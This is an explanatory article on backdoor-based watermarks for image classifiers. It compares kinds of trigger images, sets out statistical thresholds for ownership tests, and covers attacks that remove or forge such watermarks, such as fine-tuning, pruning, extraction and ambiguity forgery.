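# Trigger images in backdoor-based watermarks for image classifiers: out-of-distribution, in-distribution, pattern, noise and adversarial-perturbation triggers compared

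## How do trigger images prove who owns a classifier?

Backdoor-based watermarking marks an image classifier so that its owner can later recognise a stolen copy. During training, the owner teaches the classifier to give prearranged answers to a small, secret set of images. An independently trained classifier would match those answers only by chance, so a suspect model that gives most of them is probably a copy. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version that much later work adapts.

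An image classifier takes an image's pixels and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten labels, all animals or vehicles. Modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with very many adjustable parameters, or weights. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques*, describe training as a search for the weights that minimise a loss, a number expressing how far the predicted labels are from the true ones. The usual algorithm calculates how the loss changes with each weight and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, repeating this many thousands of times. A network's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images it labels correctly after training.

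A good classifier can be expensive to build because of the images, labelling and computation it requires, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. If a thief offers the copy as an online service, the owner can only submit images and receive labels. Researchers call this black-box access, whereas white-box access lets the owner inspect the weights. With only black-box access, the owner cannot check the weights for a signature, so the watermark has to be detectable from the labels the service returns.

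### Training the mark into the network

A trigger image is an image for which the owner has trained the classifier to give a chosen answer, called the target label. The trigger set is the secret collection of these images and their target labels. Owners have used many kinds of trigger image, and *T2S* (2026) mentions abstract patterns, training images overlaid with noise or text, images unrelated to the task, and small optimised perturbations. The resulting hidden behaviour, which appears only on particular inputs, is called a backdoor. Adi and colleagues define a backdoored network, for an error tolerance ε, as one that mislabels at most a fraction ε of ordinary images and fails to give the target label on at most a fraction ε of trigger images.

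To get both behaviours at once, the owner adds a second loss to the first. For N training images x with true labels y, and K triggers t with target labels z, the objective that Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, give for most existing methods amounts to

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) \; + \; \alpha \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(F_\theta(t_k), z_k)$$

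where F is the network, θ its weights and L the loss on a single image. The number α sets how much the triggers count. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, describe the trade-off: a larger weight harms the ordinary task, and a smaller one makes the triggers harder to learn. They settle on a weight of 1.

An owner can get a similar effect without an explicit α by controlling how often the triggers appear in training. Adi and colleagues put two trigger images in every batch, after also trying four and eight. They suspected that more triggers per batch pulled training too far towards the trigger set and slowed it down. Watermarking worked both when they trained a network from scratch with the triggers and when they added the triggers while continuing to train a finished network. On CIFAR-10, an unmarked network had a clean accuracy of 93.42% and gave the target label for 7 of 100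 abstract images. The network trained from scratch with those images reached 93.81% and gave the target label for all 100.

A network can learn a hundred arbitrary trigger labels with little disturbance to its main task because it has spare capacity. Li and colleagues point out that networks often have more weights than the task needs, so many different settings of the weights perform it about equally well. The owner picks a setting that also fits the triggers. Yang and colleagues examined activation maps from one small network watermarked with abstract art and found that the triggers activated different regions from the ordinary images. This evidence covers only a single architecture, but it is consistent with the spare-capacity explanation. If the two tasks do occupy separate parts of a network, a thief may be able to remove the watermark and keep the classifier working.

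Spare capacity may not be sufficient on its own. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) tried the same scheme on a different family of models, which encode each input as a very long vector and keep one summary vector per class. The simplest version adds up the training vectors of each class in a single pass. With 50 triggers, repeated until they made up about 1% of the training data, it matched between 3 and 8 of them on average, which is about chance. Two versions that use vectors of the same length but go back and correct their mistakes matched nearly all 50. The learning rule seems to matter here, because training has to return to the triggers that the model still gets wrong, as it does when minimising a loss.

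### From embedding to verdict

Before releasing the model, the owner creates the trigger set, trains the network on it, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which is a string that fixes the images and labels without revealing them. Adi and colleagues suggest posting the commitment on a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain.

A customer may then resell the model in breach of the licence, an insider may copy the weights, or an outsider may rebuild the model from its outputs. The thief often alters the copy before using it.

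To test a suspicious service, the owner sends it the trigger images as ordinary queries and records the labels it returns. The share of triggers that receive their target labels is called the trigger accuracy, or in some papers the watermark success rate. If the trigger accuracy exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand, the owner concludes that the model is a copy.

In Adi and colleagues' procedure for proving ownership to others, the owner gives the trigger set to a judge or other trusted party. That party checks that the target labels are wrong for those images, that the images and labels match the earlier commitment, and that the suspect model returns the target labels on all but a small fraction of the images. Anyone who learns the triggers can train them out of the model, so a disclosed set may not work as proof again. An owner who expects several disputes can embed several trigger sets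 and disclose one at a time, though a network can hold only so many before its accuracy suffers.

A useful watermark has to meet several requirements, which Boenisch (2021) collects from earlier literature in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*. It should barely reduce clean accuracy (fidelity), survive attempts to remove it (robustness), and be undetectable to outsiders (secrecy). Independently trained models should not appear to carry it (integrity). Boenisch also asks that the ownership test rarely miss a genuine copy, and notes that this conflicts with integrity, since a test that declared every model stolen would catch every copy but also flag every independent model. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, add that only the original triggers should work, because a thief who can find rough substitutes can use them to erase the watermark.

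### How many matches are enough?

Integrity depends on the threshold, and there is a textbook way to choose one. Take 100 triggers, ten classes, and target labels drawn at random. A model that guesses uniformly matches each trigger with probability 1/10, so it matches 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The number of matches M follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of m or more is

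$$P(M \ge m) = \sum_{j=m}^{100} \binom{100}{j} (0.1)^j (0.9)^{100-j}$$

For m = 16 this is about 0.04, and for m = 15 about 0.07. An owner willing to accuse one innocent model in twenty could therefore set the threshold at 16 matches, far below the 100 that an unaltered copy of the CIFAR-10 network would give.

An accusation of theft should probably meet a stricter standard. With 50 triggers and ten classes, Poursiami and colleagues require 11 matches to keep the false-alarm rate under 1%, and 14 to keep it under 0.1%. They checked these rates with 36,000 trials per dataset, querying unmarked models and models marked with someone else's triggers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the 11-match threshold gave false alarms in 0.925% of trials, compared with a predicted 0.935%.

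Real networks, however, distribute unfamiliar images unevenly across classes. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fed ten million random inputs to ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. One class received 99.6% of them, and five of the ten classes received none.

How much this matters depends on the target labels. If all the triggers share one label, a network with such a strong preference will match nearly all of them or nearly none, which makes the binomial calculation useless. Giving each trigger an independent random label avoids this problem. With ten classes, each random label has a one in ten chance of matching the network's output, so the average match rate is 1/10 no matter how strongly the network prefers some classes. Poursiami and colleagues rely on this argument, and the results for Adi and colleagues' unmarked networks are consistent with it, with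 matches on 7% of the random labels for ten classes and 1% for a hundred.

Even then, the number of matches varies more for some networks than for others. If a network gives nearly every trigger the same class, the number of matches is nearly fixed, because it roughly equals the number of triggers with that label. For 100 triggers with labels spread evenly over the classes, Choi and colleagues put the probability of 14 or more matches on their lopsided network at roughly two in a trillion. A network that guesses uniformly at random reaches 14 about one time in eight, so a threshold that is safe for the lopsided network would be far too low for this one.

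When a scheme uses a single target label, as many do, the owner has to measure how unmarked models respond to the triggers. Yang and colleagues did so for ten kinds of watermark. On CIFAR-10, the trigger accuracy of unmarked networks ranged from 0% to 18.56%, and the highest figure came from images unrelated to the task that all shared one label. With 100 triggers, 18.56% is about 19 matches, enough for the uniform-guess test to wrongly identify an unmarked model as the owner's.

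Their own method lowers the chance rate. It picks as target label the class that an unmarked network is least likely to give, and discards any trigger that an unmarked network already assigns to that class. After testing many marked and unmarked models, they set the threshold at 20%. They then tried to provoke false alarms with CIFAR-10 networks trained on similar data, with different data augmentation, or with other watermarks. The highest average trigger accuracy was 7.64%, and no model exceeded the threshold. That margin is comfortable for these triggers, but a 20% threshold may not suit others. For the unrelated images, it would be less than two percentage points above the unmarked network's score.

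*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) reports a similar result for a related problem, using networks that learn image features by comparing pictures with one another. Each setting had 16 suspect models, four of them trained on the protected data, and the best threshold varied with the marking method, the dataset and the network architecture.

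The number of triggers also matters, especially when theft has weakened the mark. Xu and colleagues calculate the queries needed for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a miss rate of 1 in 100. If the mark shows on only 10% of triggers, the owner needs 7,730 queries. That number grows with the inverse square of the percentage, so halving the percentage quadruples the queries needed.

### What a thief can do

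In fine-tuning, the thief continues to train the stolen network on clean images, updating either all the weights or only those of the last layer, hoping that the network will stop assigning the target labels to the trigger images. Pruning deletes weights or whole neurons that seem to contribute little, typically by setting the smallest weights to zero. If the triggers depend on parts of the network that ordinary images seldom activate, pruning may remove the watermark with little loss of clean accuracy. Both attacks require access to the weights.

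In model extraction, the thief sends the original classifier a large number of images, records its answers, and trains a new network on them. Distillation, in which a smaller network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, is closely related. The thief does not know the triggers and so will hardly ever query them, which leaves the new network with almost no examples of their target labels. Evidence that a watermark survives fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that any trace of it will carry over to the new network.

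Researchers disagree about how seriously to take extraction. Qiu and colleagues leave it out of their tests, arguing that it needs a lot of suitable data and a full training run, and that anyone with those resources would more likely build their own model. Yang and colleagues treat it as the main threat. They disagree partly because they consider different settings. Qiu and colleagues focus on openly published models, whose weights anyone can download, while Yang and colleagues focus on models behind a paid interface, where an outsider can see only the model's answers.

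In an evasion attack, the thief leaves the watermark in the model but screens incoming queries and returns a different label for any that look like triggers. Boenisch classes this as suppression. It works only if triggers are recognisable, and a screen that flags too many queries will also give paying customers wrong labels.

An ambiguity attack forges a proof of ownership without changing the model. In the attack Choi and colleagues describe, the attacker assigns random labels to some images, then adjusts noise added to the images until the model returns those labels. These counterfeit triggers can score as well as the genuine ones, so counting matches cannot distinguish the two sets. As a defence, Choi and colleagues generate each trigger from the previous one with a one-way hash function, so a forger would need triggers that follow the hash chain and also make the model return the assigned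 labels. The commitment used by Adi and colleagues helps only if it is dated before the model's release, because anyone can commit to forged triggers afterwards.

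## What distinguishes one kind of trigger from another?

The running example here is CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose the owner of a classifier for these classes wants triggers and starts with a training photograph of an automobile.

### Five triggers for one classifier

An out-of-distribution trigger is an image unrelated to the classifier's task, such as a piece of abstract art, as in Adi and colleagues' experiments, or a handwritten digit. *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an IBM patent, describes a handwritten "1" that the owner labels "airplane". Whether an image is unrelated depends on the classifier. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives photographs of cars as an example of triggers for a network that classifies animal species, but the same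 photographs would be ordinary data for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

An in-distribution trigger comes from the kind of data the classifier is trained on, or closely resembles it. The simplest is an unaltered photograph of a car with the target label "frog". The owner can also rotate the photograph or blend it with one from another class.

To make a pattern trigger, the owner stamps a fixed visible mark on a photograph. In Gu and colleagues' example, a car stamped with the word "TEST" is given the target label "airplane", while the same car without the word should still be classified as "automobile". Commercial software from the chip maker NXP also uses pattern triggers. It combines images of one class with a developer's secret drawing and labels them as a different class.

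A noise trigger uses random noise instead of the word. The owner draws a random number for each pixel, usually from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and adds it to the pixel's value. The result looks like a grainy photograph of a car.

An adversarial-perturbation trigger also involves small changes to many pixels, but the owner calculates them. A common method is to compute how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel, then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The car looks much the same to a person, but the classifier may now label it "truck", which would make the picture an adversarial example. The owner then trains the classifier further until it gives the picture the label the owner has chosen.

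### Four decisions behind the names

These names mostly describe what a trigger looks like. An owner makes at least four decisions when creating a trigger, and two triggers with the same name can differ on several of them.

Triggers differ most visibly in where the image comes from. Boenisch distinguishes trigger sets that the owner makes independently from those based on the original training data. In the running example, the abstract art and the handwritten digit are independent of the training data, and all the other triggers start from the car. Schemes that start from task data also differ in how much they change it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes one scheme, by Namba and Sakuma, that uses training images unchanged, and another that passes images through an encoder network, which alters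 them but keeps them similar to the originals.

Triggers also differ in whether they share a feature the network can learn or have to be memorised individually. All the "TEST" photographs contain the word, so a network can learn one rule for the whole set, and a new car photograph with the word on it should also work. A hundred abstract images with random labels have no such rule, so the network has to memorise each one. But out-of-distribution triggers don't always need memorising. If the owner labels many handwritten 1s "airplane", they form something like an extra category, which Gu and colleagues expect the network to learn to recognise.

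An owner can rely on the network memorising the trigger images, because the owner can query a suspect model with the same images used in training. Attackers usually can't, because their backdoors generally need to work on images the network has never seen, as *T2S* points out.

Triggers also differ in whether the owner needs a trained network to make them. Abstract art and the word "TEST" require no network, so the owner can mix these triggers into the training data from the start. An adversarial perturbation requires a trained network, so the owner trains once, makes the triggers and trains again. Some schemes, such as DeepSigns, fall in between. As Lee and colleagues describe it, DeepSigns creates random images with random labels without using the network, then selects those that the trained network fails to label as assigned before fine-tuning but labels as assigned afterwards.

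Finally, the owner chooses the triggers' target labels, usually one wrong label for all of them, a random label for each, or the true label. This choice matters even when the images stay the same. In *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks with 250 rotated photographs from one class. Clean accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with a single wrong label and by 2.3 with random labels.

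Other labelling rules are possible. Gu and colleagues allow a different mark and target label for each class. Blackmarks, which Lukas and colleagues survey, divides the classes into two groups and treats each answer as a 0 or a 1 depending on its group. The answers to a set of triggers can then encode a message, such as the owner's signature.

The four decisions are not fully independent. An abstract image, for example, has no true label to keep. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) observe in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking* that a clear photograph of a car labelled "automobile" would not identify a watermarked model, because any accurate classifier gives that answer. True labels are useful only on images that other classifiers often get wrong. Their scheme, frontier stitching, therefore places its triggers close to a decision boundary, where a tiny change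 to an image switches the classifier's answer.

### How published taxonomies divide the triggers

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three kinds of trigger: content, unrelated and noise. The IBM patent, by four of the same seven authors, defines a content trigger as a task image with something meaningful added, such as a word, and a noise trigger as one with something meaningless added. An unrelated trigger comes from a class outside the task. According to Lukas and colleagues, the three schemes differ only in the choice of images, and the owner embeds and checks them in the same way. The division is therefore easy to apply to a picture, but it has no place for an unaltered task photograph or an adversarial perturbation. The categories are also not exclusive, since under the patent an owner can combine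 several variants in one trigger set.

Lukas and colleagues instead group triggers by whether the owner needs a trained model to make them. Their model-independent group contains abstract art and all three of Zhang and colleagues' schemes. The model-dependent group contains frontier stitching, Blackmarks and Jia and colleagues' entanglement scheme, which trains the model so that triggers and task images share internal features.

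Jia and colleagues' triggers look like pattern triggers but depend on a trained model. The owner stamps a mark on photographs of one class and gives them the label of another, and uses a trained network to find two similar classes and decide where on the image the mark should go. Somebody who saw only the finished pictures would probably group them with the content triggers and miss this dependence.

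Two more of Lukas and colleagues' categories fall wholly or partly outside the subject of trigger images. One contains schemes that hide a message in the network's weights or internal activations. The other, which they call active, contains DAWN, which returns random labels for a small share of the queries sent to the owner's service and records those queries. If a thief trains a model on the answers, the owner can test that model with the recorded images, which the thief supplied. The owner does not choose these images in advance or train the original classifier on them.

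Hu and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) use a simpler division into out-of-distribution and in-distribution triggers. They sort triggers by their relation to the task data to explain why some watermarks are easy to erase and others take many resources to embed. Other papers use related terms with different boundaries. *Yes We can*, by Lounici, Njeh and colleagues, divides watermarks into external and internal ones, and the external ones into random noise and inputs the owner has carefully selected.

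Some definitions specify both the type of image and how it is labelled. MPAI, a standards organisation, describes trigger-based watermarking as training on randomly labelled images unrelated to the main data. This fits Adi and colleagues' abstract art well, but not Zhang and colleagues' unrelated triggers, which, according to Lukas and colleagues, all receive the same label.

### Is a car with a logo on it an ordinary image?

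A car photograph with a small logo is, pixel for pixel, mostly an ordinary car. Hu and colleagues nevertheless count superimposed logos as out-of-distribution, and their mathematics gives a reason. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of images that can occur under it. If clean images never carry the logo, the support of the clean images and the support of the triggers do not overlap. Under that condition, they prove that some internal representation S keeps as much information about the true labels as any representation can, and yet satisfies

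$$I(S(X_w);\, Y_w) = 0$$

where X_w is a trigger, Y_w is its target label, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, a network could in principle lose nothing on its main task and retain nothing of the watermark. It is easy to see how. Such a representation could treat clean images as usual and map every trigger to the same value.

This construction works for any trigger that never occurs among clean images, however many of its pixels are ordinary. It would also work for a rotated car, provided that clean photographs are never rotated that way. Yet Hu and colleagues class rotated photographs as in-distribution. They also class Jia and colleagues' scheme as in-distribution, although its triggers are task photographs with an added mark, much like the logo triggers they class as out-of-distribution. *T2S*, meanwhile, cites the same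 entanglement work as the source of its *out-of-distribution* triggers. Hu and colleagues seem to classify triggers by how closely a scheme ties them to the main task during training, and the images alone don't determine the class.

Other researchers draw the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers differently. Lounici and colleagues call a task image with a small pattern internal, because the owner makes it from task data. Lee and colleagues are much stricter and say that, among the schemes they tested, only Namba and Sakuma's, which uses unaltered training images, takes its triggers from the same distribution as the normal data. A car image with a pattern stamped on it is therefore internal for one group and out-of-distribution for two others. Any claim that in-distribution triggers are harder to detect or remove depends on which images the researchers count as in-distribution.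 The term "pattern trigger" avoids this problem because it refers only to the mark.

### What counts as noise?

"Noise" refers to several different triggers. Lukas and colleagues describe Zhang and colleagues' version as a secret mask of Gaussian noise that the owner adds to task images. If the mask is the same for every image, the triggers share an exact mark, so this is a pattern scheme with an unusual-looking pattern.

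If the owner draws new noise for each photograph, the triggers share only their statistics. According to Gu and colleagues, a network trained on noise may memorise the specific noise, so that only the original triggers work, or it may generalise, so that any noise from the same distribution works. Generalising would conflict with Qiu and colleagues' requirement that only the original triggers work, because anyone who guessed the kind of noise could make substitutes.

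Lounici and colleagues use "noise" differently, for an image made entirely of Gaussian noise and given a random label. Because this image contains no car, it belongs with abstract art among the out-of-distribution triggers. The boundary between it and a noisy photograph of a car is not sharp, because strong enough noise hides the car completely.

### Can a trigger with a true label be a backdoor?

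Frontier stitching does not fit Adi and colleagues' definition of a backdoor, which requires every target label to differ from the ground truth f(x), the label a person would give to image x. Abstract art meets this requirement because f is undefined there, so any of the ten labels is wrong. In frontier stitching, the marked network has to give every trigger its true label. Half of the triggers are perturbed images that the original network misclassifies, and the other half are perturbed images that it still gets right. Further training corrects the network's errors on the first half, and including the second half limits how far the decision boundary moves.

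True labels also change the ownership test. A perfect classifier would match every trigger without being a copy, and the unmarked original already matches half by construction. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that an unrelated network has a one in two chance of matching each trigger, reasoning that only two classes are plausible so close to a boundary. With 100 triggers and a 5% false-alarm rate, their test requires at least 59 matches. Random labels over ten classes required only 16 at the same rate.

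Researchers have tended to distinguish frontier stitching from backdoors, though for different reasons. Lukas and colleagues use "backdoor" only for their model-independent group. *T2S* separates backdoor-based watermarks from those based on adversarial samples, but its list of backdoor triggers includes small optimised perturbations that the owner assigns to a target class, so the perturbation itself does not rule out a backdoor. Under Adi and colleagues' definition, a perturbed image of a car can be a backdoor trigger if it is labelled "frog" but not if it is labelled "automobile". Lukas and colleagues' usage would exclude the image with either label, because making it requires a trained model.

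Frontier stitching still counts as a backdoor, at least in part, in the looser sense of hidden behaviour that appears only on particular inputs. The marked network correctly classifies a few secret inputs that its unmarked version got wrong. The owner uses these inputs as triggers, so it makes sense to compare them with the other kinds, although their labels are correct.

### The main schemes compared

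Different studies may measure even a well-known scheme, such as the content watermark, under different labelling rules. Lukas and colleagues give all content triggers one target class. Lee and colleagues report that, among the schemes they tested, only noise and unrelated triggers have a single target class, which implies that their content triggers had several.

| Scheme | Source of the image | Shared mark or memorised singly | Trained classifier needed to make or select triggers? | Target label |
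|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art (Adi and colleagues) | Outside the task | Singly | No | Random for each image |
| Unrelated (Zhang and colleagues) | Outside the task | Shared category, such as handwritten 1s | No | One fixed label |
| Pure noise (Lounici and colleagues) | Generated at random | Only the noise statistics are shared | No | Random for each image |
| DeepSigns, trigger-image version | Generated at random | Singly | Yes, to select them | Random for each image |
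| Content (Zhang and colleagues) | Task image with a logo or text | Shared mark | No | One wrong label, or several, depending on the study |
| Noise (Zhang and colleagues) | Task image with Gaussian noise | Shared if the owner reuses one mask | No | One wrong label |
| Entanglement (Jia and colleagues) | Task image with a pattern | Shared mark | Yes | One wrong label |
| Namba and Sakuma | Unaltered training image | Singly | No | A wrong label for each image |
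| Encoder scheme | Task image redrawn by a separate network | No visible mark | No | Random for each image |
| Frontier stitching (Le Merrer and colleagues) | Task image with an adversarial perturbation | Singly | Yes | True label |
| Blackmarks | Task image with an adversarial perturbation | Singly | Yes | One of two groups of classes |

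## How do out-of-distribution images work as triggers?

An out-of-distribution image has no correct label in the classifier's task, so the owner can assign it any label without contradicting the training data. A CIFAR-10 classifier must give every input, even an abstract painting, one of its ten labels, and its ordinary training images do little to determine which one. In MPAI's example, an unmarked network labels an unrelated image "frog" with 10% confidence, the lowest a top label can have with ten classes, so its output is spread almost evenly over them. A watermarked network labels the same image "truck" with 97% confidence.

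### Abstract images with random labels

Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and gave each a randomly chosen target class, such as "automobile" for one of them. Because the triggers are unrelated, someone who sees a few of them learns nothing about the rest. The researchers also expected the random choices to make it very hard for a thief to reconstruct the triggers by following the network's gradients.

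The network gave the target label for all 100 triggers, whether the triggers were included from the start of training or added to a finished network. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, clean accuracy was 74.01% without a watermark, 73.67% with triggers included from the start and 73.62% with triggers added later. The largest test used ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in roughly a thousand classes. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 66.64% without the watermark and 66.51% with it, and the unmarked network gave the target label for none of the triggers. Accuracy differences this small could easily come from the randomness of training. Triggers added later were easier to remove by further training than those included from the start.

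### Committing to the triggers in advance

The owner can publish a commitment to the triggers before releasing the model, and use it later to show that they did not simply record the model's answers to some odd images. In Adi and colleagues' scheme, the owner combines each secret x with a random string r to compute a commitment c = Com(x, r). The commitment is *hiding*, meaning that c reveals essentially nothing about x, and *binding*, meaning that the owner cannot later claim that c was computed from a different secret.

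For 100 triggers, the owner makes 200 commitments, one for each image and one for each label. In a dispute, the judge recomputes them all from the images, labels and random strings.

A forger who has to commit before seeing the model can only guess its answers. Adi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on unlikely runs of luck, to decide how many triggers are enough. Suppose that the model gives each of its C labels to the forger's images equally often. In its usual form, the inequality says that the probability of matching a share 1 − ε of K committed triggers is at most

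$$\exp\left(-2K\left(1-\varepsilon-\tfrac{1}{C}\right)^2\right)$$

With 100 triggers, ten classes and a tolerance of 10%, this is about 10⁻⁵⁶.

The weak point is the assumption that labels are equally frequent, because Choi and colleagues found that a real network can put nearly all random inputs in one class. An honest owner avoids this problem by drawing labels at random, but a forger can choose them. The forger could train a similar classifier, see how it labels some out-of-distribution images, commit to those labels and hope that other people's classifiers agree. The judge's checks would not expose this, but testing the same triggers on several independent models probably would.

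A trigger set may not work as proof again once it is disclosed, so Adi and colleagues also sketch a version in which the owner can prove ownership to anyone, any number of times. The owner commits to a larger set of, say, 400 images and labels. A hash of the commitments selects about half of them, which the owner opens for everyone to inspect. The owner cannot control the selection, because changing any commitment changes the hash. If the owner had included images with correct labels, which any accurate classifier would match, each would have a one in two chance of being exposed. The chance that twenty such images would all go unexposed is about one in a million.

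The owner trains the network only on the unopened half. To prove ownership, the owner uses a zero-knowledge argument, a protocol that convinces someone that the suspect model gives the committed labels for nearly all the unopened images and reveals nothing else. Random abstract images suit this procedure because opening half of them doesn't expose anything about the others. Adi and colleagues left building an efficient version as an open problem.

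### One foreign class with one label

The "unrelated" triggers of Zhang and colleagues also come from outside the task, but they all belong to one foreign class and share one target label. Besides the handwritten 1s labelled "airplane", Gu and colleagues suggest handwriting as a trigger for a food classifier. They describe the watermark as a new function added to the model, which lets it recognise the foreign class. The ownership test checks whether the suspect model can do the same.

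Li and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 network scored 78.6% without a watermark and 78.12% with unrelated triggers. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the scores were 99.28% without a watermark and 99.43% with unrelated triggers. The CIFAR-10 network was weak even for 2018, when Adi and colleagues' unwatermarked network reached 93.42%, so these figures are little evidence of how much accuracy a stronger classifier would lose.

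The network has to memorise randomly labelled abstract images one by one, but it can learn the handwritten 1s as a category and should then classify an unseen 1 as "airplane". The owner can therefore test a suspect model with new 1s, and blocking the exact images used in training doesn't help a thief.

Disclosing a single trigger reveals the whole category. An owner who wants to disclose several trigger sets one at a time therefore needs a different category for each. Gu and colleagues point out that the supply of unrelated categories is unlimited, which also makes it hard for a thief to guess the right one.

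Each match is weaker evidence of copying because the triggers share a label. Yang and colleagues' unmarked network matched 18.56% of unrelated triggers, so Gu and colleagues' claim that one query is enough to detect a copy seems too optimistic. More queries may help less than expected, because a network that happens to label one handwritten 1 "airplane" is likely to do the same with the next.

Whether the network memorises the images or learns a category depends on the labels as well as the pictures. *WAFFLE* (2020), a paper on watermarking models that several data holders train together, includes a version of the unrelated scheme that uses 100 ImageNet photographs and assigns each of the ten labels to ten of them at random. The photographs show recognisable things, but their content doesn't predict the label, so the network has to memorise them as it does abstract art.

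Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, give one shared label to images from many classes outside the classifier's task. In one experiment, they used 250 such images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The images have little else in common, but the owner trains the network to treat them as a single artificial class. A network without the watermark should assign them many different labels, and the owner can select images for which it does.

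Xiao and colleagues also found that if the trigger images are very far from the task data, unmarked models may pass the ownership test. They therefore calculate a similarity score between the two sets of images, where 1 means no measurable distance, and claim ownership only if the score exceeds 0.98. This limits how freely an owner can choose "unrelated" images, at least when the images all share a label.

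### Patches of a single photograph

In all these schemes, the owner trains on ordinary task images alongside the triggers. Sometimes the person adding the watermark doesn't have those images, for example when a company resells models its users uploaded. In *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023) replace the task data with pieces of one large photograph, which serves as the secret key.

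Their default photograph is a busy Japanese street scene. They cut it into many small patches, which they also rotate, skew and recolour. They stamp a fixed pattern on 10% of the patches and assign these a single target label. For the other patches, the original model's own answers serve as labels. If F is the network, θ₀ its original weights and θ its new ones, training minimises

$$\sum_{x \in D_c} L\big(F_\theta(x), F_{\theta_0}(x)\big) + \sum_{x \in D_p} L\big(F_\theta(\Gamma(x)), z\big)$$

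where D_c contains the plain patches, D_p the patches to be stamped, Γ adds the pattern and z is the target label. The first sum keeps the network's answers close to what they were, and the second embeds the watermark.

During part of training, the procedure also looks for the small weight changes that would do the most damage and adjusts the network to work despite them. This is meant to help the watermark survive a thief's later changes.

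With the best pattern on CIFAR-10, the marked network gave the target label to 95.66% of the stamped patches, compared with 4.87% for the unmarked network. Clean accuracy fell from 94.00% to 91.02%, a much larger loss than in Adi and colleagues' experiments. The damaging weight changes account for more than half of this loss, since clean accuracy was 92.64% without them. Trigger accuracy also depended on the photograph, rising to 98.80% with a crowded picture of animals and falling to 71.48% with a sparse picture of a bridge.

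Calling the photograph a key is somewhat misleading, because the triggers also carry a shared pattern. When Yu and colleagues stamped the same pattern on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, 97.68% of them received the target label. A thief who discovered the pattern could activate the watermark without the photograph. On a dataset of traffic signs, however, a different pattern triggered the target label on 94.42% of the patches but only 13.29% of the ordinary images.

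### Triggers generated from a secret key

Poursiami and colleagues used a secret cryptographic key to watermark their hyperdimensional classifiers, which keep one summary vector per class. The owner feeds the key to a generator, which produces 50 synthetic triggers and a pseudorandom label for each. For image tasks, the triggers are simple geometric patterns whose pixels take only two values. For other data, such as sensor readings, they are lists of random numbers.

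On MNIST, it takes roughly nine copies of each trigger for the triggers to make up about 1% of the training data. Average accuracy fell by at most 0.58 percentage points on any of the four datasets in the two versions of the classifier that correct their mistakes.

The owner needs to store only the key, and can commit to the whole trigger set by publishing a time-stamped hash of the key. A judge who receives the key can regenerate the images and labels. This should also make the forgery described earlier harder, because the forger could no longer choose labels to suit a particular set of images. They could still try many keys and keep the one that works best.

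### Does separation from the task help the owner?

The main argument for out-of-distribution triggers is that they barely compete with the task. Hyperdimensional classifiers make this easy to see. Suppose that h is the vector for a task image, h* the vector for a trigger and c the summary vector of some class. The classifier scores an input by how closely its vector aligns with c. If training on the task image adds a multiple η of h to c, the trigger's alignment becomes

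$$\langle h^*, c + \eta h\rangle = \langle h^*, c\rangle + \eta\,\langle h^*, h\rangle$$

Unrelated vectors of such length are nearly perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero. Training on either the task images or the triggers therefore has little effect on the other set. Poursiami and colleagues give this as the reason their watermarks survived continued training. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning on task images has less effect on out-of-distribution images.

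The same equation implies that a thief who trains a new classifier on the original's answers to task images builds the summary vectors almost entirely from vectors perpendicular to the triggers. The new classifier therefore learns the task but nothing about the watermark, and in Poursiami and colleagues' extraction tests the matches fell to chance. Hu and colleagues' proof about images that never occur among clean data suggests more generally that a thief could in principle remove such a watermark without harming performance on the task. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already proposed a removal attack on backdoor-based watermarks that needs only public unlabelled data and the model's answers.

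The evidence that neural networks store triggers separately from task data is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' activation maps, abstract art and ordinary images appeared to use different regions of a network. But when Adi and colleagues added a second trigger set to a watermarked network and then fine-tuned it, its accuracy on the original triggers improved. They thought this might mean that the network had stored those triggers close to the task data. They had included the original triggers from the start of training, so when triggers are added may matter as much as which images are used.

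Xiao and colleagues measure the separation between triggers and task images by comparing the network's average internal response to each and taking the lowest similarity found in any layer. They prove that, for a simple type of network, a high value of this measure guarantees a high value of another quantity, which earlier work had linked to resistance against removal. A low similarity doesn't prove that a watermark is easy to remove, because the guarantee holds in only one direction.

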